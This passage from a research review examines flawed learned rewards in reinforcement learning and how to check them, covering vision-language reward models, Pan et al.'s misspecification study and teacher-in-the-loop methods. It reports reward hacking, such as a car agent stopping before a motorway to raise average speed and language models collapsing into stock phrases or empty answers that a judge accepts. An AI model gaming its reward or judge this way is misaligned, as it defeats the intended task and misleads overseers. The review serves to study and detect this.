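The can held in front of the book breaks the assumption behind the formula. The detector rejects almost all failures but accepts this one every time, so no single value of a describes the detector. Because a particular picture triggers this error, rather than chance, an agent can learn to produce it.

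Language models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards, though the amount varies widely. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. The model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. Another model collapsed with only 30% reversed.

LEARN, the network that scored how well Atari play matched a sentence, shows both kinds of error. In task 14, the only task where its rewards significantly slowed learning, the network had failed to ground the word "jump". That failure may not fully explain the slowdown, because one of the task's three descriptions, "go down the rope and to the bottom", doesn't mention jumping, yet the network's score for it correlated more strongly with going right (0.56) and left (0.54) than with going down (0.33). Goyal and colleagues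 tested the three descriptions together, so their result doesn't show which of them slowed learning.

In the noise test on task 8, the random errors had a standard deviation of up to 1.0, although the potential ranges only from −1 to 1. The language reward still helped, even though errors that large are enough to outweigh many of the network's predictions.

The noise test was easier than it looks because the shaping formula cancels each error if the system uses the same noisy value at the end of one step and the start of the next. The consistent errors in task 14 also cancel in the long run, so they did not change the best policy, but they kept encouraging the same unhelpful actions while the agent was still looking for the goal.

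### Noise in rewards from vision-language models

Goyal and colleagues tested LEARN on separate short tasks in Montezuma's Revenge. When Huang and colleagues tried this kind of reward on the full game, agents struggled. A map of the rewards showed that agents earned them across large parts of the game, including for falling off cliffs.

Huang and colleagues traced many of these errors to how the models compare behaviour with a sentence. The models convert the behaviour and the sentence into two lists of numbers and reward the agent if the lists are similar. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share most of their words, so their lists may be similar even though the results are different. An agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine may also earn a reward for only picking up the tool.

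The researchers trained agents in three games. The table includes a version of PixL2R that judges only the current image, and an exploration bonus that rewards the agent for seeing new things and uses no language. Higher scores are better, but the scales differ between games.

| Reward added to the task reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
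| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| PixL2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| PixL2R with corrections | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| PixL2R with corrections and exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

The uncorrected language reward was worse than no extra reward in all three games. In Minigrid, it halved the score.

The correction gives the agent a reward of 1 for an instruction only once, and only if the similarity passes a high threshold. The system then subtracts the share of recent time steps at which the model accepted that instruction, because an instruction that the model accepts constantly is probably one it accepts by mistake. For example, if the model accepted an instruction to climb a ladder 30% of the time, the reward falls to 0.7.

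These corrections helped a lot in Minigrid and, together with the exploration bonus, in Montezuma's Revenge. In Crafter they lowered the score, and every version with PixL2R did worse than the task reward alone. The combined result in Minigrid was only slightly better than the exploration bonus alone. A stricter reward did less damage there, but the language added little.

*VLAW* (2026) found that a vision-language model prompted for a yes-or-no answer too often classified videos of failed robot attempts as successes. The paper counted an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced the false positives in 40 hand-labelled attempts.

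Gumbsch and colleagues changed the instruction instead of the threshold. Their method, Demo2Reward, starts with a few successful demonstrations, in which a person has marked when the task is complete. It cuts each one off at every possible point, which produces many clips of unfinished attempts. One vision-language model judges the clips, and another rewrites the instruction to correct its mistakes. The system keeps a new instruction if it raises

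share of failures rejected + 0.01 × share of successes accepted.

The small weight makes false positives count far more than missed successes. For a task of moving a can, the original instruction accepted every success but also 26.1% of the failures, and scored 0.749. The final instruction accepted no failures and 68.8% of the successes, and scored 1.007. An instruction that rejected everything would score almost as much, 1.000, so the researchers ran the search ten times and kept the best result.

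The reward model now missed nearly a third of successes, but policies trained with it did better. Their success rates rose by up to 40% on some simulated tasks. On a real robot putting a lid on a pot, the success rate was about 20% higher after around 100 attempts, similar to the rate with a hand-written reward. This real-robot result comes from only three training runs.

The 0% false positive rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes from the same three demonstrations that the system used to choose the instruction. All the failures in the test were unfinished versions of a correct attempt. None showed an arm holding a can in front of its target, so the test couldn't reveal whether the system would wrongly count that as a success.

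Some of the improved instructions also became less accurate as English. One described a blue stick as red, apparently because the model perceived it as red. A teacher who read this instruction to check the reward would think it was wrong.

### What more capable agents do with a flawed reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied how an agent's ability affects the damage from a flawed reward. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated environments and varied factors such as the size of the agent's network and the length of training. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. Five of the nine rewards led to misaligned behaviour. In four cases the behaviour changed suddenly once the agent was capable enough.

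In one example, a car had to join a motorway, and the reward was the average speed of all traffic. Smaller networks learned to merge. Larger ones learned to stop the car before the motorway, because merging slowed down the many cars already on it. Average speed rose, but the stopped car made no progress. Testing the smaller network would not have revealed this problem.

Agents exploited some of the flawed rewards even though these were positively correlated with the true reward. A correlation that describes typical behaviour may not hold for the exceptional behaviour that training selects for.

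Pan and colleagues divided the flaws into three types, and rewards learned from language can have all of them:

- Misweighting means that the reward measures the right things but gives them the wrong importance, as when GPT-4o penalised a danger zone by 1 point instead of 5.
- An ontological error means that the reward uses the wrong measure for the right idea, as when GPT-5 used the closeness of a robot's hands to a box in place of contact.
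- A scope error means that the reward covers only part of what matters, such as the last image of a task but not the route.

Later studies have found the same problem in both simpler and more complex systems. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), an agent in a small grid world was rewarded according to a cheap sensor's reading of how clean the world was. The agent discovered two separate ways to exploit the sensor on its own. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model that collapsed until 94% of its answers were just "Thought Process:", because the model judging them tended to accept phrases of that kind.

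*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy to do well under a set of plausible rewards, all sufficiently correlated with the true one, so that exploiting a flaw in only one of them is less rewarding. This should suit vague descriptions, which often have several reasonable meanings, but it won't help if every reward in the set shares the same flaw.

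### Checking a reward before training

The most common check is to test the reward model on recordings it was not trained on. The test should include near misses and count false positives separately, since overall accuracy can hide them. Even if a detector rejects all of 40 randomly chosen failures, its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 7%.

Researchers can easily make near misses by altering existing recordings or their instructions. Huang and colleagues reversed videos, added "do not" to the start of instructions, joined two tasks in the wrong order, and cut off the second half of a two-part task. The videos no longer matched their instructions, but the reward models still gave them high scores.

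A fixed set of recordings becomes less representative of the agent's behaviour as the agent improves. Better models also make mistakes that are harder to recognise. In one study from Gupta and Joshi's survey, a checker correctly rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak language model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

A reward model that scores well on recordings can still train robots poorly. RoboReward outscored 21 other models on its developers' own test, but when Gumbsch and colleagues used it to train robot arms on four simulated tasks, the arms almost never succeeded.

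Another check compares how the learned and true rewards rank a set of behaviours, as in the tests of EARS. This shows whether the reward is right in general, but it can miss a single serious mistake. Suppose a learned reward ranks 500 behaviours perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first. Only 499 of the 124,750 pairs are in the wrong order, so the alignment score is 0.992, but an agent trained on this reward would choose the worst behaviour.

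Checking the behaviours that the learned reward ranks highest is therefore more useful. *Robots That Know What to Ask* does this by averaging the true reward of the 20 paths with the highest learned reward. Outside an experiment, nobody has the true reward, but a teacher can judge the top few behaviours. Tung and colleagues' system already searches for the highest-scoring arrangement of the objects to use as a target, so showing the teacher an image of that arrangement would take almost no extra effort.

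### Watching the trained policy

Some errors appear only after training, because the agent finds behaviour that nobody thought to test. A person can watch a sample of attempts that earned a high reward and count how many succeeded. If the reward keeps rising while this count stays flat, as it did for Gumbsch and colleagues' nut, the agent is exploiting a mistake in the reward. Pan and colleagues also proposed automatic detectors that compare a new policy's choices with those of a trusted policy, which must already be available.

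One good training run can't show that a reward is reliable. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers trained a language model ten times against the same judge. Five of the runs collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers that the judge accepted.

One way to correct a mistake is to add it to the training data. A teacher could hold the can in front of the book, say "the can is in front of the book", and then put the can on top of the book. That would give Tung and colleagues' detector a hard negative example. But if the two arrangements produce the same boxes in the image, more training won't teach the detector to distinguish them. It would need a second camera or a measure of depth. Researchers should therefore check that the reward model receives the information it needs before they ask for more demonstrations.

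### Explaining the reward to the teacher

A teacher can also check a reward without waiting for the agent to misbehave. *Verification and Learning Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that has learned from a driver who stopped for a person walking two dogs. The car might have learned to stop for people only, for people with dogs, for people or dogs, or for any object. All four rewards fit the demonstration, but some would let the car hit a dog on its own.

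Their method works like this:

1. The agent learns a reward from the demonstrations.
2. The teacher picks a situation and asks the agent to explain its reward there.
3. The agent gives the reward and how much each feature contributed to it. For example, it might show that "dog" counted for very little.
4. The teacher approves or rejects the explanation.
5. If the teacher rejects it, the agent presents explanations from other rewards that also fit the demonstrations, and the teacher picks the closest one.
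6. The agent updates its reward and repeats the process until the teacher approves every explanation.

Mahmud and colleagues report that the method helped the agent learn the intended reward in five test environments. It depends on the teacher asking about the right situations. A teacher who never thinks of a dog without an owner, for example, won't ask about one, although the researchers suggest that software could choose some of the situations.

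### A robot that names what it is unsure of

In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (May 2026), the robot looks for the gap in its learned reward by measuring how much each feature varies across a teacher's demonstrations. If a mug stays upright in all ten demonstrations but passes anywhere from 5 to 40 centimetres from a laptop, the teacher clearly cared about the tilt. The distance may not matter, or the teacher may have been too busy keeping the mug level to control it.

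To decide whether a feature varies a lot, the robot compares the feature's variation in the real demonstrations with its variation in simulated ones, where the demonstrator either did or didn't care about it. It then names the feature it is unsure of and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. When it learns from both sets, it gives the named feature a high weight in the new demonstrations and a low weight in the old ones, and does the opposite for the other features.

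In simulation, this recovered the true reward better than asking about random features. It helped least when the neglected feature was height above the table, because paths that handled the other three features well were often low anyway.

The researchers then tested the idea with 12 people and a real robot arm that carried a mug. They told participants the four goals: keep the mug upright, low, away from electronics, and away from people. Each participant taught the robot in three ways. The robot either just asked for demonstrations, first showed how it would currently do the task, or named the feature it was unsure of. An experimenter read the robot's lines aloud. Participants demonstrated each of two tasks three times with each method, giving 216 demonstrations in total.

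| Measure | No guidance | Robot shows its path | Robot names the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in reward recovery | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Workload score | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Seconds per demonstration | 17.3 | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| Participants who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Reward recovery is the true reward of the paths that the learned reward ranks highest, expressed as a fraction of the range between the best and worst test paths. Naming the feature improved reward recovery significantly more than either alternative did (p < 0.001), and it was the only method that improved it on average. The gain was small, about 2% of the range. Workload, time and preference did not differ significantly between the methods.

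Most of the gain depended on the weighting. When the researchers weighted all the demonstrations equally, naming the feature produced a change of −0.017, about the same as the other methods. When they applied the special weighting to all three methods, the differences between them were no longer significant. The gain may therefore come more from using information about what the teacher was concentrating on than from better demonstrations. If no feature were named, however, there would be no good reason to use that weighting.

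Participants mostly reported focusing on the named feature, and they controlled the other features less carefully. After watching the robot's path, they often misidentified what the robot had failed to learn, even though they knew all four goals. This is a problem for any check that relies on a person watching a policy. Some participants still liked seeing the path because it gave them something definite to correct, so a robot could reasonably both name the feature and show the path.

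In this study, the researchers chose the feature in advance, so the robot always named the right one. The test therefore doesn't show how well people would respond to a robot that sometimes asks about the wrong feature.

The robot's own wording was also ambiguous. When it said it was uncertain how to handle the laptop, some participants kept the mug as far away as they could, while others moved it closer than before to show a safe working distance. The researchers suggest showing a picture of the intended behaviour along with the feature's name.
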